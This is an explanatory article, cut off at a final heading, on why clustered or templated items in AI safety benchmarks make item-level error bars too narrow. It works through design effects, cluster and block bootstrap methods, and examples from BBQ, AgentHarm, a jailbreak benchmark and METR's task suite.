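# Block resampling for AI safety benchmarks whose test items are clustered

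## What the error bar on a safety score means, and how shared templates break it

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that evaluators use to estimate how often an AI model behaves unsafely. Each scored test case is an *item*, which may be a single prompt or a longer task in which the model acts as an agent. Evaluators usually report a rate, such as the share of items on which the model gave an unsafe answer. To compare the safety of two models, they report the difference between the two rates.

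The rate is often reported with a margin of error. In the system card (the safety document published with a release) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single-turn harmful requests, ± 0.73 points. The earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%, ± 0.16. Readers judge the 1.67-point gap against those margins. But a margin of error describes how much a score might have changed if the test had gone differently, which could mean another run of the same prompts, other prompts of the same kind, or other kinds of prompt altogether.

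The distinction matters because test writers usually produce items in batches, by filling in one template many times or drawing a dozen questions from one document. Items that share an origin form a *cluster*, and their results tend to be similar. A model that passes one version of a template will probably pass the next. Anthropic's test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a political test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and a test of coding agents in which each of 61 harmful requests runs 10 times. The coding test yields 610 results, but they are not 610 separate pieces of evidence about harmful requests in general.

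### Standard errors, intervals and tests

The *standard error* of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if the sampling that produced it were repeated many times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent items and an unsafe rate p. With 500 items and an unsafe rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 7.4% to 12.6%. The multiplier is 1.96 because the average of many independent items roughly follows a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre.

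*Coverage* is how often intervals built by a given method contain the true value. A 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95%.

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, typically that the two models have the same unsafe rate, and checks whether the observed difference is too large to attribute to chance. The *type I error rate* is how often the test reports a difference when the null hypothesis is true, and a 5% test is valid if this happens at most 5% of the time. If an evaluator reports a difference whenever its 95% interval excludes zero, the type I error rate is 100% minus the interval's actual coverage, so an interval that is too narrow produces false differences more than 5% of the time.

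### Resampling one item at a time

Instead of using a formula, an analyst can estimate the standard error from the data by resampling. The *bootstrap* redraws items from the benchmark as if the benchmark were the population. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, sets out the item-level version, which for 500 items runs as follows:

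1. Draw 500 items at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others drop out.
2. Compute the score on the items drawn.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times and keep every score.
4. Put the scores in order and take the 25th and the 975th as the ends of a 95% interval. Their standard deviation estimates the standard error.

A *permutation test* compares the observed result with its values after rearrangements that make no difference if the null hypothesis is true. When two models answer the same items, the natural rearrangement is to swap their labels, which reverses the sign of the difference. This is the *sign-flip test*, and Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, implements it item by item:

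1. For each item, subtract model B's score from model A's, and average the results.
2. Toss a coin for each item and, on heads, reverse the sign of its difference.
3. Average again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
5. Count the observed average along with the 9,999 others and find the share of all 10,000 that lie at least as far from zero as the observed one. This share is the p-value, and a 5% test reports a difference when it is 0.05 or less.

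The library tries every pattern of signs when there are 12 items or fewer, but 500 items have 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns, so it has to use a random sample of them. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) shows that random sampling still keeps the type I error rate at or below its nominal level, provided that reversing the signs leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. This property is called *exchangeability*, and it generally fails when the signs of items from the same template are flipped independently.

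A bootstrap that resamples individual items assumes that the items are independent, just as the formula does. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average and warns that questions drawn in related groups violate that assumption for both methods.

Suppose the 500 prompts come from 25 templates with 20 fillings each. A bootstrap that draws items singly takes about 20 from every template, give or take four or five. The mix of templates hardly changes between redrawn sets, so the spread of the scores reflects very little of the variation that new templates would bring. The sign-flip test has a similar problem. If model A does better on all 20 fillings of a template, flipping each item's sign separately at random turns that advantage into roughly ten pluses and ten minuses, which mostly cancel. The rearranged averages then fall too close to zero, and the observed average looks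 more unusual than it is.

### Three targets

Whether any of this is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about the model. The observed score for the 25 templates with 20 fillings each might estimate any of three quantities.

The narrowest quantity the score can estimate is the model's rate on exactly these 500 prompts. The prompts are fixed, so the only randomness comes from the model, which usually samples its words and may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If the model always gave the same answer, a single run would measure this rate without error. Miller works through a case with right-or-wrong scores and question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, where the model's randomness accounts for two-thirds of the variance of a single-answer score and the choice of questions accounts for the rest. Asking each question several times reduces the variance from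 the model's randomness but not the variance from the choice of questions.

A somewhat wider target is the rate on new prompts from the same 25 templates. The fillings now vary too, but the templates stay fixed. This target suits an evaluator whose templates are a complete list of what matters, for instance one template for each of 25 uses that a policy forbids.

The widest is the rate on new templates. It suits an evaluator who sees the 25 templates as a few of the many ways a user might ask for something harmful, and it is probably what most readers take a safety score to mean. The choice of templates is then also a source of error, and the interval has to account for it.

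*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws part of this distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. For a templated benchmark, though, "similar" could mean new fillings of the same templates or new templates, and the usual interval is far too narrow for new templates.

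Economists have argued over the same choice. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, hold that whether to adjust for clustering depends on how the data arose. In sampling, the adjustment is justified when the population contains clusters that the sample does not. They simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters, in which a treatment had an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, and took a random 1% of the units. The ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. The ordinary one was right because the sample included every cluster in the population. If the 100 clusters had been a small draw from a much larger number, the clustered one would have been right for the same data. An analyst therefore cannot tell which standard error is right by inspecting the data. For text classifiers,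 Anglin asks analysts the equivalent question of whether the classifier will ever be used on texts from outside the collection at hand.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied how well automatic grades for summaries correlate with human grades. They built 95% intervals for the correlation from half of the summarization systems and half of the documents, then checked how often the intervals contained the correlation found in the held-out half. For one metric's system-level correlation, the intervals did so 58%, 70% and 68% of the time on three datasets when only the documents were resampled, and 82%, 98% and 94% of the time when the systems were resampled too. Resampling only the documents gives a reasonable interval for the particular systems in the data, but a poor one for new systems.

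The choice of target also determines how to weight the items. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, imagine a medical trial with three clusters of 10 patients and three clusters of 100. The treatment effect is 5 in the small clusters and 1 in the large ones, so it averages about 1.4 over patients and 3 over clusters. In a benchmark, the clusters are templates and the effect is model A's advantage over model B. Weighting items equally gives the advantage on a prompt picked at random from the benchmark, while weighting templates equally gives the advantage on a typical way of asking. A template may have 100 fillings only because its slot was easy to fill, which is a weak reason to give it ten times the weight of a template with 10.

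The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares several ways of weighting the subjects in *MMLU*, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, for 15 models. The top model led the second by 9.8 points with equal weight per subject and by 10.7 with equal weight per item, and the ranking stayed the same. In the example here, weighting templates equally is the same as weighting items equally, because every template has 20 fillings.

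### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

How much the choice of templates adds to the error depends on how alike the results within a template are. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), written ρ, is the share of the variance in item results that lies between clusters:

ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

At ρ = 0 the template has no effect on the result, and at ρ = 1 all fillings of a template give the same result. The example uses ρ = 0.2 for illustration. With an average unsafe rate of 10%, the templates' unsafe rates then have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so many templates almost never get an unsafe answer and a few get one at least a third of the time.

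The effect on the standard error follows in a few lines. Let there be k templates with m fillings each, so that n = km, and let every item result have variance σ². Two results from the same template have only the template's contribution in common, so their covariance is ρσ². Results from different templates are uncorrelated. The sum of the m results from one template then has variance mσ² from the items themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items, which makes mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Summing over k independent templates multiplies this by k. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², and since km = n,

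variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that n independent items would give. The second is the *design effect*, which Anglin traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the item count by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be as informative as the clustered ones.

For 20 fillings and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the effective sample size is 500/4.8, or about 104. The standard error grows by a factor of √4.8 ≈ 2.19, from 1.34 percentage points to 2.94. The 95% interval around an unsafe rate of 10% widens from 7.4%–12.6% to 4.2%–15.8%.

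Adding more fillings per template would barely help. With 100 fillings per template, the benchmark would have 2,500 prompts but an effective sample size of 120, and adding still more fillings could not raise it above k/ρ = 125. Spreading the original 500 prompts over 50 templates with 10 fillings each would raise it to about 179 without more model runs.

Even a small ρ can make the standard error much larger when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* reports that, at ρ = 0.01, clustering multiplies the standard error by 1.04 with 10 observations per cluster, 1.41 with 100, and 3.31 with 1,000.

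The false alarm rate of an item-level test comes from the same factor. The test reports a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 item-level standard errors. If the target is new templates, the real standard error is √4.8 times as large, so the threshold sits only 1.96/2.19 ≈ 0.895 real standard errors from zero. With Φ(x) for the share of the normal curve below x, the chance of crossing the threshold in either direction when the null hypothesis is true is

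2Φ(−1.96/√4.8) ≈ 0.37

A nominal 5% test thus gives a false positive in about 37% of comparisons between equally safe models, and the matching 95% interval covers the true difference about 63% of the time. For new fillings of the same templates, the item-level error bar is too wide instead. The variation between templates drops out, so the variance is (1 − ρ) = 0.8 times the item-level figure, and the same test gives a false positive about 3% of the time.

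| Target | What varies | Variance relative to independent items | Standard error at a 10% unsafe rate | Type I error rate of a nominal 5% item-level test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These 500 prompts | The model's answers | At most 0.8; zero if answers never vary | At most 1.2 points | At most 3% |
| New fillings, same templates | Fillings and answers | 0.8 | 1.2 points | 3% |
| New templates | Templates, fillings and answers | 4.8 | 2.9 points | 37% |

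These are large-sample approximations. They treat the average over templates as normally distributed, which is tolerable with 25 templates but gets worse with fewer, or when unsafe answers are so rare that they all come from a handful of templates. Outside those cases, the approximation does well. Anglin simulated classifier results with about three texts per person and an ICC of about 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.2. The formula predicts coverage of about 93% for that design effect, and the item-level bootstrap in the simulation averaged about 92%.

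In a comparison of two models, ρ has to be the intraclass correlation of the item-by-item score differences, which may be quite different from that of either model's scores. If a template is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out of the difference, but variation in model A's advantage from one template to the next remains. In the simulations of *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, tests that ignored such variation between clusters had false positive rates as high as about 20% to 50%, depending on the size of the clusters and the amount of variation. Even a very small amount of variation could produce a rate of about 20%.

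## How much shared sources inflate the error in real AI test sets

Benchmark makers usually document how many items come from each source, but an analyst has to estimate ρ from models' results.

### Three safety sets and their sources

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a language model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions. The team wrote 325 templates by hand. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths lesson, and the question is who is bad at maths. The items from a template vary the labels and order of the two people, ask the question in a negative or non-negative form (who is good at maths?), and include or leave out a sentence that settles the answer. This yields 58,492 items, an average of about 180 per template, with a range of 8 to 200. Some templates are also related, because the team usually wrote at least two for each stereotype.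 *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version for Bangladesh, still uses this design and expands each template into eight items by combining two contexts, two question forms and two answer orders.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks that need several tools, such as finding a passport forger and ordering a fake passport by email. It has 110 base behaviours, ten for each of 11 categories of harm. Each behaviour has four versions, with a detailed or less detailed request and with or without a hint about which tool to call first, making 440 tasks in total. With four items per cluster, the design effect cannot exceed 4, so the ordinary standard error is too small by at most a factor of two. *AgentHarm* presents its "110 base and 440 augmented tasks" as an advantage over agent benchmarks with 10 to 30 tasks, but 110 is the safer count for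 a claim about new harmful behaviours.

The third set concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) started from 264 plain harmful requests, or seeds, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They gave the models each seed unchanged and then rewritten with known attacks, such as role-play. They implemented twelve attacks and analysed eleven. If every seed goes through all eleven, each model faces 2,904 attack prompts, although MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it applied to which seeds. Each attack prompt belongs to two clusters, since it shares its seed with up to ten others and its attack with up to 263. The human labels that the team used to calibrate its automated judge are even more concentrated, covering 859 responses that come from 15 seeds.

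### Estimating ρ and the clustered standard error

The usual estimate of ρ comes from a one-way *analysis of variance*, which splits the variation in the results into a part between clusters and a part within them. For k clusters of m items each, with n = km, it takes three steps:

1. Compute the between-cluster mean square, MSB. Square each cluster mean's distance from the overall mean, add up the squares, multiply by m and divide by k − 1.
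2. Compute the within-cluster mean square, MSW. Square each item's distance from its own cluster's mean, add up the squares and divide by n − k.
3. Combine them:

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW)

The formula subtracts MSW from MSB because cluster means differ a little by chance even when the cluster has no effect. MSW estimates the within-cluster variance, and MSB estimates that variance plus m times the between-cluster variance, so subtracting removes the within-cluster part. In the running example, with 20 fillings per template and an unsafe rate of 10%, MSW would be about 0.072 and MSB about 0.432, which gives 0.36/1.80 = 0.2. When clusters differ in size, an adjusted average size replaces m. The estimate can be slightly negative, in which case analysts usually set it to zero.

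A similar-looking ratio, (MSB − MSW)/MSB, measures the *reliability* of a cluster's mean, or how well 20 fillings estimate one template's own rate. It is 0.83 in the same example. For any nonzero ρ, reliability approaches 1 as the number of fillings grows, so using it in place of ρ in the design effect formula gives a result that is far too large.

An analyst can also skip ρ and compute a *clustered standard error* directly. Miller gives this formula for it:

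SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score of item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score over all n items. The triple sum runs over the clusters and, within each cluster, over every ordered pair of different items. A pair adds a positive amount when both scores are on the same side of the average and a negative amount when they are on opposite sides. The sum omits pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes independently drawn clusters. The factor 1/n² comes from averaging over n items. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the pairs' contributions roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains, whereas if they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation.

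When each item's product with itself is added to the triple sum, each cluster contributes the square of its surplus, which is its number of unsafe answers minus the number expected at the overall rate. At an overall unsafe rate of 10%, a template with 20 fillings should have 2 unsafe answers. A template with 8 has a surplus of 6 and contributes 36, and one with none has a surplus of −2 and contributes 4. If the fillings were independent, a template would contribute 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 on average. The design effect is the actual average contribution divided by 1.8. This method doesn't require clusters to have equal sizes or equal correlations.

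### Single scores

In 2024 Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models of the time. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test with three or four questions per passage. At those ratios, a 95% confidence interval based on the ordinary standard error contains the true value about 48%, 70% and 93% of the time.

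*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 30 models. It tests whether they know what a technician should do when a monitoring system in a building or plant raises an alarm. Engineers had written 118 rules, each linking a logical combination of sensor readings to a list of maintenance actions. The team's software worked out every set of readings that would trigger a rule and turned each set into multiple-choice questions. Of these, 5,180 ask for the correct action, about 45 per rule. De Silva and colleagues estimated ρ separately for each model and got values between 0.872 and 0.914, with a mean of 0.896. From this they derived a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

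That value of ρ is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. With ρ near 0.9, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules, but on average only 18.8% of rules have an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules averages 0.222, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.25 for a model that is right 75% of the time and just under 0.2 for one that is right 60% of the time. The team also computed intervals with the rule as the unit of analysis, which were 3.2 times as wide as the question-level intervals. Squaring 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10, which implies an effective sample size of about 500.

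The 0.9 figure is probably the reliability of a rule's average, which is 0.92 for 45 questions at ρ = 0.2. If so, the 5,180 questions are equivalent to only about a tenth as many independent questions for estimating how a model would do on new rules, rather than a fortieth.

### Differences between two models

Clustering may inflate the error of a comparison between two models much less than the error of a single score, because difficulty that the models share cancels. Suppose each model's results in the 25-template example have a variance of 0.09, with 0.018 between templates and 0.072 within them, and the two models' template rates correlate at 0.9 because a template that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The between-template variance of the difference is 2 × 0.018 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0036. If the models' results on single fillings within a template correlate at 0.5, the within-template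 variance of the difference is 2 × 0.072 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.072. The ρ of the difference is therefore 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.072), or about 0.05, and its design effect is 1.9, compared with 4.8 for a single score.

This happens only if the models agree more about which templates are hard than about which fillings are hard. ρ stays at 0.2 if the correlation is 0.9 at both levels, and rises to 0.33 if the correlation is zero between template rates and 0.5 within templates. Miller's formula for paired comparisons covers all three cases because it replaces the scores with the difference between the models' scores on each item.

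In DiagnosticIQ, the error from shared sources partly cancels when two models are compared. For the gap between the top two models, De Silva and colleagues got a t statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.43 with questions as the unit and 0.66 with rules as the unit, neither of which is significant. The gap itself hardly changes, so its standard error roughly doubles, while the standard error of a single score roughly triples.

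The most detailed measurements of ρ for score differences between models come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the analysis-of-variance estimate to the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten of a public leaderboard. The median ρ was only 0.001, but subjects average about 859 questions each, so the median design effect was 1.88.

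Three pairs had design effects far above the median: 31.5 for the fourth and fifth models, 6.7 for the fifth and sixth, and 11.5 for the sixth and seventh. In these pairs the two models' item scores correlate at only 0.45 to 0.49, and Kotawala attributes the large values to gaps that come mostly from particular subjects. In the four pairs with a correlation of at least 0.9, the design effect was between 1.0 and 1.4. Models that answer almost alike have little room to differ by subject, whereas two models with different strengths may score far apart in law and about the same in physics.

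Correcting for clustering can change whether the difference between two models is statistically significant. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.61 percentage points, which is about 15 ordinary standard errors but only 2.6 clustered ones, based on Kotawala's figures. The fifth led the sixth by 1.88 points, which is 4.0 ordinary standard errors but only 1.6 clustered ones, so that lead is no longer significant at the 5% level after the correction.

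These results come from only 14 subject categories, which are few for estimating how much subjects vary. When Kotawala redrew the 14 subjects 1,000 times, the estimates of ρ for the three extreme pairs stayed above zero in at least 95% of the draws. Sorting the questions into 14 random groups gave a ρ of about zero, as expected. Sorting them into four groups by difficulty gave a median ρ of 0.019 and a maximum of 0.19, but those groups are based on the models' own results, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a common origin. If the 14 subjects are the only ones an evaluator cares about, the argument of Abadie and colleagues applies and the ordinary standard error is the right one.

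Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, resampled whole subjects instead of single questions on the older MMLU, which has 57 subjects. This raised the standard error of the top model's lead over a rival on an earlier version of the leaderboard by only 3%, from 0.00402 to 0.00414. For the third-ranked model's lead, the standard error rose by about 12%, which reduced the lead from 1.81 standard errors to 1.61, just below the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645.

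But that leaderboard ranks models by the average of six benchmarks, and Yang and Chen resampled the other five item by item. MMLU has a weight of one sixth, so only one thirty-sixth of its variance enters the variance of the average. If the top model and its rival disagree on about a fifth of MMLU's questions, the 3% rise implies a design effect of about 3.5 for the difference on MMLU alone.

In the same study, treating subjects rather than questions as the unit greatly increased the standard error of single scores. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and averaged each one's scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. MMLU accounted for 9% of the variance of that average with questions as the unit, and 87% with subjects as the unit. The variance of the MMLU score must therefore have grown about 65-fold, and its standard error about eightfold.

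In some benchmarks, each result is a comparison between two models. For *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 groups of four related research papers and had four models each propose an experiment for every group. A fifth model judged the proposals in all six pairings, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, and the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. A difficult group of papers does not lower every model's result, since one proposal in a pair can still win. Some correlation remains, probably because each proposal is in three comparisons and a good one tends to win them all. The judge also saw every pair in both orders, and Wang and colleagues counted the two verdicts as one case because counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample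 size.

### What makes the inflation large

Solving the design effect formula for ρ gives a value for each of these results. The values are approximate because the formula assumes clusters of equal size.

| Result | Cluster | Items per cluster | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, single score | Passage | 16 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM, single score | Problem | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
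| RACE-H, single score | Passage | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| DiagnosticIQ, single score | Rule | 44 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals, comparisons | Group of papers | 6 | 1.11–1.27 | 0.05–0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro, difference, median pair | Subject | 859 | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| MMLU-Pro, difference, most affected pair | Subject | 859 | 5.6 | 0.036 |

The number of items per cluster affects the inflation at least as much as how similar those items are. The most affected MMLU-Pro pair has a far lower ρ than DROP but much larger inflation, because its clusters are about 50 times as large. ρ is hard to guess from the type of test. DROP and RACE-H both have several questions per passage, yet their ρ values differ by a factor of six. Inflation is greatest when an evaluator reports a single score from a test with many items per source. It can be nearly as large when comparing models with different strengths, and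 is smallest when comparing models that behave almost alike.

The test sets in the table cover reading, mathematics, building maintenance, research planning and general knowledge, but not safety. Safety results could cluster more or less than these do. For example, results on prompts made from the same template will cluster more if the model refuses based on the topic of a request than if it reacts to particular words.

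The unsafe-response rates that Maple and colleagues report for each hazard give a rough estimate of clustering in one safety set. Before any attack, the rates run from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, and differences between hazards account for about 4% of the variance in responses. Under attack, the rates run from 14.78% to 22.66%, and that share falls below 0.5%. These rates are averages over eight models, and a single model's rates may vary more between hazards. They are also grouped by hazard, not by seed, which is the narrower source. The way the seeds were chosen probably reduces the correlation within them before any attack, because the team kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 screening models, then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. This removes many of the very easy and very hard requests that would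 otherwise make the seeds differ.

Clustering can inflate the variance by different amounts in the three safety sets because their cluster sizes differ. For BBQ, a ρ of just 0.1 between items from the same template would mean a design effect of about 19, so the 58,492 items would be equivalent to about 3,100 independent ones. AgentHarm's design effect can never exceed 4. In the jailbreak benchmark, the attacks may matter more than the seeds. If every seed is combined with every attack, each attack covers 264 prompts while each seed covers only 11, so a ρ of 0.02 within attacks inflates the variance as much as a ρ of 0.53 within seeds. An evaluator who wants to estimate how a model would fare against new attacks has only eleven clusters.

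## Bootstrapping whole clusters or blocks

The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole templates, with all their prompts, instead of single prompts. This preserves the correlation between prompts from the same template. It also lets the mix of templates change from one resample to the next, which it hardly does in an item-level bootstrap.

### The cluster bootstrap step by step

For the benchmark of 25 templates with 20 fillings each, the method has four steps:

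1. Draw 25 templates at random from the 25, with replacement. On average nine of them drop out, and others appear two or more times.
2. Take all 20 results of every template drawn, twice over if the template came up twice.
3. Compute the unsafe rate on these 500 results.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times and read off the 95% interval from the sorted rates, as in the item-level bootstrap.

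To compare two models, the analyst computes both rates on the same redrawn templates and records the difference. If templates differ in size, the number of results varies between redrawn sets, so each rate is the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of results in that set.

With clusters of equal size, the variance of the redrawn scores has a simple formula. Each redrawn score is the average of k independent picks from the k cluster means, so its variance is

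(1/k²) × Σ_c (ȳ_c − ȳ)²

where ȳ_c is the mean of cluster c and ȳ is the overall score. This is also the square of Miller's clustered standard error, so for a plain average the two methods agree. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as a median or a fitted curve.

With k clusters, the formula gives on average (k − 1)/k of the true variance, because cluster means lie closer to their own average than to the true rate. With 25 templates, the standard error is 2.88 percentage points instead of 2.94, but with two templates the formula gives on average only half the true variance.

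### Resampling at several levels

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a nested form of the method to put error bars on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR finds it by fitting a falling curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's task suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times.

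Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and took 10,000 samples from a bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw task families with replacement, as many as the suite contains.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Fit the curve to the redrawn results and read off the time horizon.

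METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times. It recomputes these weights for every redrawn sample. The resulting intervals for a model's time horizon often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its estimates. A sample that happened to contain easier tasks would raise every model's time horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's figure.

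The second and third levels are not needed to capture the variation within families. The observed averages of two families already differ partly because of the tasks each one happens to contain and partly because of luck in the attempts. Redrawing families alone picks up all of this, and redrawing tasks and attempts as well counts some of it twice. In the template example, the variance between templates is 0.018 and the variance within them is 0.072, so redrawing templates alone gives a variance of about

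(0.018 + 0.072/20)/25

Redrawing the fillings too adds nearly another 0.072/20 inside the bracket. This raises the standard error from 2.94 to about 3.16 points, so the nested interval is conservative, at 8% too wide. The excess is larger when ρ is lower, and at ρ = 0 the variance nearly doubles.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) computes its 95% intervals by resampling whole task families in METR's data 1,000 times, without resampling within families. The two releases it uses have 79 and 50 families, but some models have results on far fewer, and one model's analysis in the older release rests on only five. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the assumption that all results are independent "certainly wrong". They use the same 79 families but instead fit a model in which each family has its own effect on difficulty.

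### Blocks in time and on maps

Statisticians first resampled blocks for data that have no clusters. For example, a day's temperature resembles the previous day's, and the resemblance fades over the following days without any natural boundary. A bootstrap that draws single days destroys this resemblance. Hall (1985), in *Resampling a coverage pattern*, proposed resampling for spatial patterns and noted that it distorts some of the interactions in the data and so introduces bias.

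Carlstein (1986), in *The Use of Subseries Values for Estimating the Variance*, cut a time series into adjacent blocks of fixed length that do not overlap. The method computes the statistic on each block and uses the variance between blocks, suitably rescaled, to estimate the variance of the statistic on the whole series. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, let the blocks overlap, which gives the *moving-block bootstrap*. For a series of 1,000 days and blocks of ten days, it works like this:

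1. List every run of ten consecutive days. There are 991, starting on days 1 to 991.
2. Draw 100 of these runs at random, with replacement, and join them end to end into a new series of 1,000 days.
3. Compute the statistic on the new series.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the results.

*Theoretical comparisons of block bootstrap methods* (Lahiri, 1999) showed that overlapping blocks are a better choice than non-overlapping ones, because they give a less variable estimate with the same bias to a first approximation. Blocks of random length typically do worse than blocks of fixed length.

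Each join between blocks creates a pair of neighbours that never occurred in the data. This matters when the statistic depends on neighbouring values, as the correlation between one day and the next does. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) describes the standard solution, which is to pair each day with the day before it and then draw blocks of these pairs.

The analyst also has to choose a block length. A block of ten days contains nine pairs of neighbouring days, five pairs of days that are five apart, and no pairs that are ten or more apart. The moving-block bootstrap therefore gives the correlation between days j apart a weight of only 1 − j/ℓ, where ℓ is the block length, and no weight when j is ℓ or more. If the correlations are positive, the estimated variance is too small. Longer blocks reduce this bias, but each new series then contains fewer blocks. With blocks of 250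 days, each series contains only four, and the variance estimate becomes erratic.

The best length balances the two errors. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ and the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to ℓ/n for a series of n days, so the mean squared error is roughly

A/ℓ² + Bℓ/n

for some constants A and B. This is smallest at ℓ = (2An/B)^(1/3), so the best block length grows with the cube root of the length of the series. A series eight times as long needs blocks only twice as long. But A and B depend on the correlations, which the analyst doesn't know. Bühlmann observes that block length has no practically relevant interpretation and that tools for checking it were still undeveloped.

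On a map the blocks are squares. Iranpanah, Mohammadzadeh and Taylor (2011), in *A comparison of block and semi-parametric bootstrap methods for variance estimation*, simulated correlated values on square grids and compared the moving-block estimate of the variance of the mean with its true value. On a grid of 24 by 24 sites, the average errors were as follows:

| Side of block | Weak dependence | Strong dependence |
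|---|---|---|
| 2 | −57.5% | −87.4% |
| 3 | −46.3% | −79.0% |
| 4 | −36.9% | −71.0% |
| 6 | −32.0% | −59.5% |
| 8 | −32.8% | −54.1% |
| 12 | −50.7% | −64.8% |

The estimated standard error was too low at every block size. Small blocks separate observations that depend on each other, while blocks with a side of 12 are so large that only four cover the map. Even at the best block size, which can be found only by simulation, the estimate was about 18% too low under weak dependence and 32% too low under strong dependence.

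When sites are scattered unevenly over a map, placing the corner of a block at each site means that crowded areas supply most of the blocks. Lahiri and Zhu (2006), in *Resampling Methods for Spatial Regression Models Under a Class of Stochastic Designs*, constructed a case in which this method's variance estimate does not converge to the right value as the amount of data grows. They instead place the blocks on a regular grid that does not depend on where the sites are.

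Lahiri and Zhu's simulations also show that adding sites to the same region may not improve coverage. One set used a region of 12 by 12 units with evenly spread sites, dependence that reached 4 units and blocks of side 4. Nominal 90% intervals for the regression's intercept covered the true value 75.0% of the time with 100 sites, 75.6% with 400 and 70.2% with 900. Doubling the region's sides while keeping 900 sites raised coverage to 79.0%. In a benchmark built from templates, adding sites to the same region is like filling the same templates more times, and enlarging the region is like adding templates.

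### Templates have no block length

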